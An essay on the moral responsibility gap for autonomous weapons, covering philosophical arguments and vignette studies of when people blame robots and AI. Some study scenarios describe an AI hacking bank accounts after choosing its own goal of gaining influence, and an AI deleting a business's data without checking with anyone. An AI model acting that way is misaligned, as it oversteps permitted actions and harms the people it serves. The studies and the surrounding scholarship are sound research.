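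### Child soldiers and the paradox of punishment

The responsibility gap depends on the middle region where Sparrow placed child soldiers, whose acts are their own but whom we cannot blame. The adults who give the orders do not control all of a child's decisions, but the child does not grasp the full moral meaning of killing and so cannot understand how a punishment is connected with the crime. Sparrow wrote that when child armies fought in Angola and Liberia, "no one is in control", and that civilians died with no one responsible.

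Sparrow found it hard to imagine robots getting beyond the child's position. If a robot did, we could punish it, and so its suffering would matter. It would be a person, and we would have to mourn its destruction as we mourn a soldier's death. Sparrow called this a paradox because armies wanted robots so that they could fight without losing soldiers, and these robots would be soldiers. *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* (Zárdai 2023) poses a similar dilemma. Machines without capacities close to ours are not fit to be held responsible, but creating machines with those capacities and sending them out to kill and be killed would be cruel.

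The paradox is a good reason not to build such a robot, but it doesn't show that the robot couldn't be held responsible for what it did. Armies also want autonomous weapons for their speed and resistance to jamming, and a government that cared only about those advantages might build one anyway. There would then be no responsibility gap, but robots would count among the casualties of war.

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, attack the comparison between robots and children. They agree that sometimes nobody is fully responsible for a killing. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger, in Britain, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But the Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight, and Simpson and Müller think its leader, Joseph Kony, and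 his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. They also argue that it is negligent to give even a permissible task to someone who lacks the competence for it, just as someone who lets a learner drive off alone is responsible if the learner crashes.

This seems right about Kony, and Sparrow's remark that nobody is responsible for killings by child armies is hard to defend. The reply works less well for robots, because the comparison with learner drivers closes the responsibility gap only if the robot is incompetent. Once a learner passes the driving test, responsibility for the driving moves from the instructor to the learner. If a robot passed every test that an army could reasonably set, its commander would no longer be negligent in using it, but the robot still couldn't take over the responsibility.

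### Failures for which nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller accept that when a machine has less autonomy than a child, nobody may be at fault for some of the wrongful deaths it causes, and they argue that this can be tolerable. In their first example, engineers must build a bridge to a certain "tolerance level", the degree of reliability required once we weigh the cost of building it against the harm its failure would do. If the bridge collapses because the engineers put too much sand in the concrete, they are to blame. If it collapses because someone drives a seven-ton lorry over it when it is marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. But if it falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, and making it strong enough would have wasted money needed elsewhere, nobody is to blame.

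They treat a robot's mistakes in the same way. Regulators would set the required reliability, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the robot only in approved conditions. Each would be to blame for failing in their own part. If all of them did their jobs and the robot still attacked, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants, nobody might be to blame for that civilian's death. Someone might still owe compensation, as a drug company may owe it for a rare side effect of a drug it was right to sell.

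An obvious objection is that travellers choose to use a bridge and benefit from it, whereas civilians in a war zone never agreed to face robots. Simpson and Müller answer with an example in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so we expect 40 deaths. One policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million of them but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Expected deaths fall to 11, but the policy is unfair to the million, whose risk rises fivefold for the sake of everyone else. Another policy removes the risk for half the population and cuts it to 1 in a million for the other half. Expected deaths fall to 10, and although the benefit is unequal, everyone is safer than before.

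Simpson and Müller hold that robots could resemble the second policy. The side that uses them removes the risk to its own soldiers, and enemy civilians are also safer if the robots kill fewer of them than human troops would. They therefore require that the risk to civilians be lower than with an all-human army and as low as is technically feasible.

*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, objects that Simpson and Müller's bridge framework treats a decision as if it were a malfunction. Suppose an army trains a battalion so well that it meets both conditions, and one of its soldiers then commits a war crime. We would still want to know whether that soldier deserved punishment, however well the battalion behaved on average. The objection is fair for a robot that decides, but Simpson and Müller apply the framework only to machines whose ends are fixed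 by their programmers, such as a simple drone that dives at the nearest lorry. For those machines, they have a good answer to Sparrow, which is that some deaths will be nobody's fault, as in other dangerous activities, and we can reasonably ask whether the risk was justified instead of who is to blame.

### Officers who answer for the robot

Even if a robot does decide to kill, an army could settle beforehand who will answer for it. A rule of strict liability for the commander, which Sparrow expected armies to adopt, would do this. Simpson and Müller think a strict legal standard may be worthwhile because it would push armies to prevent unjust deaths. The Gradient's essay, criticising the philosopher Stephen Kershnar, argues that such schemes are limited because finding someone to hold accountable is easy, while Sparrow asked whether anyone deserves to be. Strict liability could compensate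 a victim's family and make officers more careful, but it would not by itself make an officer guilty.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, argue that a person can fairly be held responsible for what military robots do if that person agreed to it beforehand. Someone of high rank, such as a president or general, would sign a "blank check" accepting blame or praise for whatever the robots did. Signing would be a condition of holding the prestigious office. The signatory would need no causal connection to a particular killing beyond having agreed, just as a ship's captain accepts blame for the acts of subordinates. They admit that this resembles scapegoating, but think informed consent removes the unfairness. They say the army should not use the robots if nobody will sign, and suggest asking serving officers now whether they would.

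Consent answers the complaint that the officer never agreed to the risk, but it is more doubtful that consent transfers blame. If a father volunteered to serve his son's prison sentence for murder, we might admire him, but he would not become the murderer. An officer who signs does more than the father, because signing lets the robots into the war. Even so, the officer deserves blame only for the gamble, if it was reckless, and we could blame the officer for that without a signature. After signing, the officer still may not know the robot's reasons for killing, and so could not give them to the relatives.

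Kiener (2025) defends strict moral answerability, the idea that a person can owe others an answer for a harm without having been at fault. This idea might fit the signatory better. An officer could then owe the family an explanation, an apology and help without having chosen to kill the prisoners.

Other writers think that officers deserve blame in the ordinary way and that Sparrow worries too much about them. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that those who kill in war always share responsibility with those who direct them. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier who took part in the rape of a fourteen-year-old Iraqi girl and murdered her and her family. Green had told a combat stress team four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and his superiors let him continue serving. Schieman holds that Green's guilt doesn't reduce theirs, and that commanders of robots have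 the same duty to know what their forces can be trusted to do. He compares this with the American Captor, a sea mine that launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. The navy was responsible for the mine because it decided where and when to lay it. Sparrow objects that holding commanders responsible may be unfair to them, and Schieman replies "so much the worse for fairness".

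Green's superiors, however, had plenty of warning. They were to blame because of what they should have known, which is a negligence standard and less harsh than strict liability. If a robot with a spotless record killed prisoners for a reason that no test had revealed, there would be nothing its commander should have known. Schieman recognises that the hardest cases will be machines that seem to understand a situation but lack some moral sensitivity, yet he still insists that humans are responsible for them.

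Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes the assumption behind the unfairness charge, that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. Wood (2024) similarly holds that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon and for what follows. An officer can usually keep the aircraft in its hangar, and so has real control over whether anyone dies. That control justifies blaming an officer who sends the aircraft out carelessly. But it does not show that the officer chose to kill these prisoners, so the officer may be to blame for something less than the crime.

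### Robots that respond to blame

Sparrow may have been too quick to rule out holding the machine responsible. The Gradient's essay accepts that military robots will not suffer but argues that they can still be blamed. A robot that has to tell combatants from civilians will make mistakes, so its engineers will want it to learn from criticism. The essay uses "machine guilt" to mean an internal state that represents an action as wrong, and how wrong it was, and makes the robot revise how it rates similar actions. The state need not feel like anything. Blaming such a robot would do much of what blaming a person does. It would mark the act as wrong and call for an acknowledgement, which the robot could give by reporting that it was changing its representations.

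Disabling or destroying the robot might not count as punishment, if punishment has to harm someone. The essay therefore uses "punishment*" for treatment that resembles punishment and expresses condemnation but does not hurt. Punishment* could still reform the offender, deter others and show the enemy that the army took the crime seriously. If we make human offenders suffer only because they would not otherwise reform, we lose nothing when a robot can reform without suffering. The essay also answers Sparrow's paradox by arguing that a robot that feels no pain and has abilities in only one domain would have little or no moral status, so we could blame it without having to mourn it.

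This is a serious challenge to the link between punishment and suffering, which Sparrow had already called uncertain for theories based on reform. But near its end the essay concedes that engineers could instead make the robot revise itself as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. The robot would then need no punishment, and the process would look very much like a repair. Champagne and Tonkens had objected to an earlier proposal to reprogram violent robots because it might prevent the next atrocity but would leave the first one unpunished. People who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer will make the same objection to machine guilt, since the robot has lost nothing it cared about. Whether a robot can take the blame therefore depends partly on what punishment is for, which philosophers disagree about even for humans.

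### Whether there is a gap at all

Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, argues that the responsibility gap is an illusion. If an autonomous weapon is a genuine decision-maker, it is responsible for its decisions and also has rights, or at least interests. If it isn't, responsibility falls on the people who designed, built and used it. Robillard believes that no computer program will ever be conscious, so he thinks humans will always be the ones responsible. He also fears that talk of gaps will encourage engineers and officers to think they are "off the hook".

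The fear is reasonable, but Robillard assumes that whoever makes a decision is responsible for it. Child soldiers are a counterexample, because they decide to shoot but we don't hold them fully responsible. Robillard could reply that children don't make decisions in the full sense, but then his two options would leave out beings that decide in some lesser sense, which are the ones that worried Sparrow.

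Another reply, from Maximilian Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2025), is that harm caused by AI leads to an "abundance" of responsibility, with too many responsible people rather than too few. Many people contribute to a modern weapon, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* adds that when several AI agents act together, their instructions may come from many sources, including other agents. It concludes that it is hard to blame any one individual. Both points can be true, since twenty people may each deserve some blame when none deserves all of it. But if each was only a little careless, none of them decided to kill prisoners, and Kiener's argument may not satisfy relatives who want to know who did.

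Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace the problem to how we think about responsibility, not to advanced technology. That would explain why the debate keeps returning to children, corporations and military hierarchies. Scholars also disagree about whether a gap would matter. The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but denies that we need to see these gaps as a problem. Champagne (2025), in *'Responsibility' plus 'Gap' equals 'Problem'*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This argument is hasty, because a bridge collapse in an extraordinary flood is a calamity, yet we can accept that nobody was to blame for it. More than twenty years after Matthias named the responsibility gap, *The Start Button Problem* found no consensus on how to close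 the gap in moral responsibility.

Someone who rejects Sparrow's argument can still reach his conclusion. Mukerji (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Drones*, relies on the principle that only those capable of responsibility should make morally significant choices. This principle doesn't require proof that no human is to blame. Even if a general willingly accepted responsibility for every death, it would be wrong to leave the choice to a machine that could not be held responsible for it. But the principle applies only to weapons that make choices, so it matters whether the robot really decides.

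### The argument from respect

In 2016 Sparrow developed a different objection, which would apply even to a robot that never hit the wrong target. He drew on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1972 argument that whatever we intentionally do to another person, even in war, must be "aimed at him as a subject", so that he can recognise himself as its object. A soldier who checks whether a man is a combatant before shooting him has at least considered that the man might have a right not to be attacked, and so has treated him as a person. Sparrow suggests that when a robot selects the man, nobody treats him as a person in this way, and that killing him without any human intention seems profoundly disrespectful.

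Sparrow then concedes that this reasoning treats the robot as the killer. We could equally say that an officer kills the man by means of the robot, and that the relation is therefore between the officer and the man. The officer doesn't know who will die, but neither does someone who launches a cruise missile or lays a mine. If respect is possible with those weapons, Sparrow sees no clear reason why it should be impossible with a robot. The strongest version of the argument therefore succeeds only if the robot itself does the killing, and Sparrow doubted that anything short of a moral agent could do that.

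Sparrow does not discuss a further difficulty, which arises if the robot is a moral agent. Such a robot could look at the man, recognise him as a person and decide whether he was a legitimate target. Someone would then have decided, and the relation that Nagel requires might hold between the robot and the man. So the argument seems to work only if the robot has enough agency to come between the officer and the victim, but not enough to take the officer's place. The child soldier occupies much the same position in the argument about blame.

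Sparrow therefore falls back on what people think the use of such weapons expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on custom. Sparrow cites a survey that found widespread hostility to letting robots kill people, and interprets this hostility as a belief that killing by robot treats human beings like vermin. This version of the argument works even if the robot is only a tool. The officer's weapon is the whole robot, not just the missile it fires, so the argument holds even though the missile hurts no more than it would if a pilot fired it. Sparrow thinks this is enough to justify a treaty banning autonomous weapons, though he admits that the case is much weaker than critics of the weapons might like.

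Simpson and Müller expect the custom of seeing killing by robot as disrespectful to change. Shoppers were reluctant to use self-checkout machines at first and then got used to them. Artillery kills people whom the gunners never see, and hardly anyone now thinks it more disrespectful than fighting face to face. If robots become as familiar, sending one to kill may no longer be an insult. Familiarity doesn't always bring acceptance, though, and Sparrow can point to chemical weapons, which people came to regard as evil in themselves only after a long argument. But his case does depend on what people continue to feel, which we can't learn from a survey done before 2016.

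Jenkins and Purves (2016) replied that Sparrow had found no real moral difference between autonomous weapons and those that armies already accept. They added that if an army could permissibly send soldiers, and robots would kill fewer civilians, sending robots could be consistent with respect. Sparrow had considered a related claim, that civilians might prefer robots to badly trained nineteen-year-olds with guns. He thought this preference justified little, because an army that says it will otherwise send its soldiers has in effect coerced the civilians into agreeing. That coercion is a good reason not to call their choice consent, but a weaker reason to ignore what they want, since they are the ones who would die if the army sent the soldiers instead.

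## Experiments on when people blame the robot

Sparrow's third scenario and his argument from respect both depend partly on how people react to robots that kill. Psychologists can measure these reactions with a vignette experiment, in which people read versions of a story that differ in one detail and then give their judgments. If researchers assign the versions at random and one group blames the machine more, the detail probably caused the difference.

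In most of these experiments, participants judge how much blame the machine deserves. Some experiments also measure perceived agency, the degree to which people see a thing as able to think, plan and control its actions. Perceived agency is closer to Sparrow's question than blame is, but neither is quite the same as a judgment that the machine decided.

### Calling a machine a robot

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, tested whether a label alone could make people blame a machine. In their first study, 145 people recruited online read short accounts of accidents in settings such as factories and hospitals. In one, a worker at a car plant is repairing a conveyor belt when a sharp metal rod pierces their shoulder. Some readers learned that an "autonomous fabrication robot" had been moving the rod, and others that a "fabrication machine" had. The accounts were otherwise identical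 and contained no information about choices or internal states. Each person read four accounts with a robot and four with a machine, and rated each robot or machine from 1 to 7 on agency and blame. The agency items included whether it could exert self-control. The blame items were whether it had caused the accident, was morally responsible for it and was blameworthy.

People rated the robots 0.27 points higher than the machines for agency and 0.29 points higher for blame. In a second study, with 143 people, the differences were 0.30 and 0.35. These differences are small on a seven-point scale, but they held across many kinds of accident.

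Dawtry and Callan thought that people blamed the robots more because they saw the robots as having more agency. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of the label into a part that runs through perceived agency and a part that does not. In the first study, the label raised perceived agency by 0.27 points. Among things with the same label, each extra point of perceived agency went with 0.57 extra points of blame. Multiplying the two gives the part that runs through perceived agency, about 0.15 points, or roughly half of the label's total effect on blame. The remaining part was too uncertain to distinguish from zero in the first study, but not in the second, so perceived agency may be only part of the explanation.

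This evidence is weaker than the evidence that the label matters, because chance determined only which label people saw, not how much agency they perceived. Readers who already wanted to blame a robot might have rated its agency higher to match. Dawtry and Callan did not test for this, but they thought it unlikely because earlier research had found that the mental states people perceive affect how much they blame.

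The label also combined two changes, from "machine" to "robot" and from no description to "autonomous", so we can't tell which one mattered. If it was "autonomous", the readers may have been drawing a sensible conclusion, since the word gives some reason to think that nobody was steering the machine. One of the three blame items asked only about causing the accident, so even a landmine would score highly on it.

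### Whether perceived agency explains the blame

In their second study, Dawtry and Callan also asked whether the robot or machine could feel anything, such as emotions. Ratings were close to the bottom of the scale for both, and calling it a robot instead of a machine changed them by only 0.01 points. If people deny feelings to robots and machines equally, feelings can't explain why they blame robots more. Ratings of feeling also had no detectable relation to blame once the analysis accounted for agency. These participants evidently did not apply Sparrow's test of whether a machine can suffer, since they put some blame on things they thought felt almost nothing. But because nearly everyone gave the lowest ratings, the study could not show how people would assign blame if they believed a robot had feelings.

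Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, tried to create that belief. A small humanoid robot told participants that it had let a runaway train kill four miners when it could have diverted the train and killed one. For about half of the participants, the robot also looked down, its eyes glowed blue, and it said that it felt guilty and ashamed. The researchers ran the study online with 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people, and then in a Dutch laboratory with another 106. Each time, participants rated the emotional robot higher for feeling and more than a point higher for agency. The difference in agency was about four times the effect of Dawtry and Callan's label.

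Yet perceived agency did not predict blame in any of the three studies. Average blame online was about 3 out of 7 or lower, and the people who met the robot in person were unwilling to blame or punish it. The emotional robot's apology may have hidden a link between agency and blame, if people blame a machine more when it seems more capable but less when it seems sorry. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that whatever makes a robot seem more intelligent will also make people blame it.

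Other evidence suggests that people consider what a machine could do to them as well as how well it thinks. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 Americans rate 26 things, including 14 AI systems, several animals and a rock, on scales from 0 to 100. Cicero, a program that negotiates and deceives in the board game Diplomacy, had the highest agency rating of the AI systems, at 39. The researchers also measured what they called moral agency, by asking how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. On this measure, Tesla's self-driving car scored highest of the AI systems, at 55, about the same as a chimpanzee and well above Cicero. A Roomba vacuum cleaner scored 23 and an adult human 94.

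The car may have scored highly because people were thinking about danger, since a car can kill someone and a board-game program can't. If so, an armed drone might also score highly, though the list contained no weapons. Ladak and colleagues also found that, across the AI systems, moral agency was about as closely related to perceived feeling as to perceived agency. Dawtry and Callan's finding about feelings may therefore not extend beyond the kinds of machine they described.

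The newest of these studies found little connection between perceived agency and blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks, 36% gave the AI system a share of the fault in at least one of their two cases. One juror assigned 65% of the fault to a system that had deleted a business's data "without checking with anyone first". But the correlation between the fault jurors assigned and the agency they perceived was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the true figure could be zero. The test was not very sensitive, because the agency questions concerned the AI systems that jurors used every day, not the ones in the cases. Still, Dawtry and Callan's explanation may work best for very short stories, where readers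 have little information except a name.

### Abilities, orders and goals

In their third study, Dawtry and Callan described an armed humanoid robot called ABTAC to 282 people and varied the robot's abilities. One version had state-of-the-art sensors that gave it a detailed and accurate picture of its surroundings, and the other had cameras, microphones and motion sensors. The versions also differed in how well the robot recognised people and tracked targets, and in how closely a human oversaw it. Everyone then read the same story about a raid to capture or kill a terrorist. An officer orders a technician to deploy the robot, which fires its machine gun in circumstances that are "not fully clear". The team finds two dead men and a wounded civilian girl, who later dies.

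People rated the more sophisticated robot higher than the simpler one for both agency (4.24 against 3.15) and blame (3.53 against 2.95). This supports the view that perceived agency affects blame, because this time Dawtry and Callan had set out to change how much agency people perceived. However, they changed several things together. A reader might have blamed the more sophisticated robot more because no human was watching it closely, or because a robot with such good sensors ought to have noticed a girl. A reader could hold either view without thinking that the robot decided to kill her. The robot's blame score was also below the midpoint of the scale, and people blamed the officer and the technician considerably more.

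Human control made a larger difference in an experiment by Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan, according to *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, an NC State press release that includes their abstract. They asked 164 people to divide the blame for workplace failures among a human, a robot and the surroundings. People blamed the robot almost as little as the surroundings when it was not autonomous, and almost as much as the human when it was. The press release states that people "usually blamed the robot" when it was autonomous, but according to the abstract, humans still received the most blame overall.

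That fits Hellström's prediction that blame will rise with autonomous power. We should also expect it from attentive participants, because the person does the task when operating the robot, but the robot does it when the person is only monitoring. These participants were responding to a real difference between the two situations, whereas Dawtry and Callan's first participants had seen only a difference in names.

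Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, separated a machine's choice of means from its choice of goal. In their story, an AI system steals money by hacking into bank accounts. Just over 50 people read each of three versions. In the first, the user tells the system to make money by hacking. In the second, the user asks only for money, and the system chooses the method. In the third, the system also chooses the goal, having worked out that money would increase its influence in society. In a later study with 160 people, they reversed the roles in the first two versions, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking.

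| Instruction to the hacker | Blame when an AI does the hacking (0–100) | Blame when a human does the hacking (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 47 | 87 |
| Make money | 74 | 94 |
| None, since the AI sets its own goal | 73 | No such version |

People blamed the AI much more when it chose the means, but no more when it chose the goal as well. Whose goal the machine served apparently made little difference to these participants, although it seemed to matter in the case of Sparrow's aircraft. Groups of about 50 could miss a small effect, however. Blame also didn't keep rising with autonomy, contrary to what a simple reading of Hellström would suggest.

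The jump from 47 to 74 has another possible cause. The user asks for a crime in the first version but not in the second, so readers may have blamed the AI more in the second because nobody else had chosen the crime. The difference between 47 and 87 is easier to interpret because both figures are for obeying the same order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human who obeys as someone who could have refused, and an AI as more under its user's control.

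In a further study, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model, which interpreted the request for money and planned the theft, and a tool that carried out the plan. The tool received more blame (79) than the language model (70), the opposite of what we would expect if people blamed whatever made the decision. The story described the tool as acting autonomously, which may have affected the ratings. But people also seem to blame the part of a system closest to the harm. They might blame a drone that fires a weapon more than the software that picked the target.

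### Readers who would not judge a drone

Some people reject the idea of blaming a machine, and researchers often leave them out of the results. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz gave 720 people a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Military commanders and their lawyers have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but the blast would endanger a child. Depending on the version, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI decides either to launch the missile or to cancel the strike. Participants judged whether the decision was morally wrong, rated from 0 to 100 how much blame the pilot, drone or AI deserved, and explained their answers.

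The researchers searched the explanations for phrases such as "it's a machine" and "merely programmed". By this measure, 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone denied that it could be a moral decision-maker. The researchers excluded these people because they wanted to compare moral judgments of humans and machines, and someone who thinks a drone can't do wrong isn't judging it morally. Most of those excluded had given the machine little or no blame.

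For Sparrow's question, the excluded participants are at least as interesting as the rest. The story stated that the drone made the decision, but about half of its readers would not treat it as a moral agent. They might still have accepted that it decided, seeing it as something like a child soldier, able to decide but not fit to blame. "Merely programmed" sounds more like the view that the robot is a tool, though. It is also unclear how often people blame the robot, since nearly two thirds of the mock jurors gave the AI no fault in either case.

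Among those who accepted the story's premise, cancelling the strike generally attracted more blame than launching it, because most people wanted it to go ahead. Compared with this overall gap, the pilot's was 7.2 points wider and the machines' was 7.2 points narrower. In follow-up studies, participants thought the human, the drone and the AI had almost exactly the same duty to launch, so the difference did not come from a belief that machines should follow different rules. Malle and colleagues think it came from the chain of command. A pilot follows an approved plan by launching and defies it by cancelling, but readers may have imagined the machines as outside the hierarchy.

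They tested this by calling the drone "autonomous" only once, at its first mention. The difference between drone and pilot was then small enough to be due to chance. They concluded that readers now saw the drone as part of the command structure. However, this was a new sample, and the original difference had also been small, so the change could itself be due to chance. The exclusions are another problem. The researchers compared everyone who read about the pilot with only about half of those who read about the drone, and the half who were willing to judge a drone may assign blame differently from other people.

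### A robot's looks and a live dispute

People's willingness to judge a machine may depend on what they imagine when they read the word "robot". In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz used drawings to control what people imagined. In their story, a runaway train in a coal mine will kill four miners unless a repairman, an AI or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", depending on the version, diverts it towards a single miner. The text about the robot was always the same, but some people saw a drawing of a mechanical robot and others saw a humanoid one.

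Earlier research had found that people blame a human more for diverting the train and a robot more for doing nothing. In the first experiment, with 633 people, participants blamed the mechanical robot more for doing nothing (31 points out of 100) than for acting (24). They blamed the humanoid robot about 10 points more for acting, as people do with a human. But chance would produce the difference between the two robots about one time in nine. A second experiment, with 941 people, did not reproduce the result, and participants blamed even the mechanical robot more for acting. A third, with 423 people, had results in the same direction as the first, but they were not conclusive.

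Some evidence thus suggests that a robot's looks affect moral judgments, but it is much less reliable than the evidence about labels. The drawings also changed which choice people blamed, without making them blame the humanoid robot more overall. This research does not show that a government could help persuade the public to see its weapons as mere tools by giving them a boxy shape.

The share of people who refused to blame any machine also varied, from 23% to 36% across the three experiments. In the third, among people who saw pictures, 45% rejected the AI as a target of blame and 26% rejected the robots. In *AI in the Sky*, by contrast, readers had been more willing to judge the AI than the drone. Such refusals evidently depend on details of the story, so we should not treat any one of these percentages as the share of the public that thinks machines can't be moral agents.

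In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 40 students each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. After some small talk, the student had two minutes to find items in the room and would win $20 for finding seven. According to the University of Washington, every student found at least seven, but Robovie told each student they had found only five. Most argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating.

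In 50-minute interviews afterwards, 26 of the 40 students (65%) held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would have held a human, but more accountable than a vending machine. Ackerman, in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*, adds that half thought Robovie was conscious, while only about 30% thought it had emotions. A long interview is better evidence of what people believe than a mark on a scale, and these students had really lost something. But the sample was small and made up entirely of students, and nobody had been hurt.

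A researcher in another room controlled Robovie throughout the experiment, so in Sparrow's terms it belonged to the first scenario, along with the Predator. The researchers had deliberately hidden the operator from the students, who understandably blamed the robot for a judgment it had not made. People who see only the drone above them, and not its pilot, could make the same mistake.

Participants in Lee and colleagues' laboratory study also met a talking robot that a person was secretly operating, but they did not want to blame it. One likely reason is that this robot only told them about imaginary miners, while Robovie took away its participants' prize. The studies also differ in country, robot and method, so we can't be sure. If a personal loss does make people more ready to blame a robot, then experiments with uninvolved readers may underestimate how readily the relatives of someone killed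 by a drone would blame it.

### Ratings and beliefs

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people mean it literally when they say a robot knows something. They had 513 Americans read a story in which Jarvis uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or does not. Then either a dry season leaves many local people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers.

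When the story gave Jarvis this knowledge, people agreed that Jarvis knew, about as strongly for the robot as for the employee and the company. They were less willing to say that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water, again for all three. Stuart and Kneer then offered alternatives to "knew", including the same word in quotation marks and the phrase "had information". People rated the wordings much the same for the robot as for the human, although someone who was speaking figuratively, or taking the intentional stance for convenience, might have preferred one of the alternatives for the robot.

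This is weaker evidence than it looks that people literally ascribe knowledge to machines, because the story contained the sentence "Jarvis knows this". Asking whether Jarvis knew therefore partly tested whether people had read the story. Anyone who knows something also has information about it, so a person could agree with all of the wordings without revealing which they would have chosen themselves. The experiment does show that readers did not resist the idea of a robot that knows things, unlike the many people who refused to judge the drone.

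People blamed the robot less when the water made people ill than when the rain prevented any harm, although people usually blame someone more when the outcome is worse. The effect was statistically weak, and clearest when the robot knew of the danger. Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that people look harder for a responsible human when real harm has occurred. If they are right, people may be most willing to call a robot guilty when little is at stake, and more reluctant after a killing. That would be the opposite of the effect of a personal loss, and no experiment here tests the two together.

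Vignettes have a more basic limitation as evidence for Sparrow's question, because many of them describe the robot as deciding. The drone in the missile story and the repair robot in the mine both "decide", and the robot Jarvis can take its own decisions. Readers can accept this as part of the story. Their answers then show how they would judge a machine that decided, but not whether they think any real machine does.

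A rating scale can also make a vague reaction look like an opinion. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave an average of 47 points out of 100 to an AI that had carried out a crime its user had fully specified. They probably didn't all think the AI had partly decided on the theft. Some may have meant that it was a dangerous product, had caused the loss, or should have had better safeguards. The mock jurors' explanations were similarly mixed. One gave an AI system 35% of the fault for deleting files, but added that it could delete them only if its deployer's settings allowed it.

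In Dawtry and Callan's first two studies, a different name was enough to change such ratings, so they are poor evidence of what a machine can do. Manufacturers and armed forces therefore have some influence over how people judge a weapon, because they choose its name. But a shift of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale is much weaker than a considered belief that the robot decided, and most participants probably never asked themselves whether it had.

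The participants were also mostly students or members of the public who had signed up for online studies. None of these researchers set out to recruit soldiers or weapons engineers. If those groups were inclined to say that a robot decided, it would count for more, because they know how the machines work. A more direct test would be to explain to soldiers and engineers exactly how a weapon had picked its target, then ask them who had decided to kill and let them answer that nobody had.

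## Surveys and experiments on whether blaming the robot excuses humans

In Sparrow's third scenario, people want to say that the robot itself made the decision, and they feel uncomfortable holding a human responsible for what it did. The first reaction doesn't guarantee the second. People might blame both the robot and its commander, just as we can blame both a murderer and the person who knowingly supplied the gun.

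Moshkina and Arkin's *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* reports an online survey that the US Army Research Office funded and that closed in October 2007. Of the 430 people whose answers they used, 234 had experience of robotics research and 127 had military experience. The survey contrasted a robot that a soldier controls, and that serves as an extension of the soldier, with an autonomous robot that controls its own decisions, including decisions to use lethal force. Participants then said how responsible various parties would be for a lethal mistake. The table gives the percentages who answered "significantly" or "very significantly".

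| Party | Mistake by a human soldier | Mistake by a robot that a soldier controls | Mistake by an autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soldier | 86% | 89% | Not on the list |
| Senior military authorities | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Politicians | 44% | 48% | 58% |
| The robot's designer | Not on the list | 41% | 71% |
| The robot | Not on the list | 18% | 41% |

Participants were more than twice as likely to hold the robot responsible when it was autonomous. Among those with military experience, 33% held the autonomous robot responsible, compared with 45% of the general public. Robotics researchers were close to the average, at 40%. The participants were volunteers interested in the subject, and, as in many vignette experiments, they had read in the survey that the robot made the decisions.

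More people also held the senior officers, politicians and designers responsible when the robot was autonomous. This may not show that blaming a robot excuses nobody, because the list of answers no longer included the soldier at the controls, whom 89% had held responsible. Participants may have shifted the soldier's share of the blame to the other four parties, which gained 72 percentage points between them. That sum is only suggestive, because percentages of people aren't amounts of blame.

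### The retribution gap

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher predicted that people would sometimes look for someone to punish even when nobody deserved it, a mismatch he called a "retribution gap". *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023) sets out the two premises of his argument. The first is that there is a responsibility gap, and the second is that people want to hold somebody responsible and punish them when an agent causes harm.

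Danaher worried that people with an unsatisfied desire to punish might blame a programmer who had taken every precaution, or blame the robot and overlook a careless officer. Manufacturers and armies could exploit the second mistake by encouraging people to blame the robot. And if courts repeatedly refused to punish anyone for deaths that the public thought criminal, people might lose trust in the law.

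Kneer and Christen tested part of this with Sparrow's story of the surrendering soldiers. They used answers from 307 people, 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. In their version, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but its pilot bombs the soldiers instead. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Everyone rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths.

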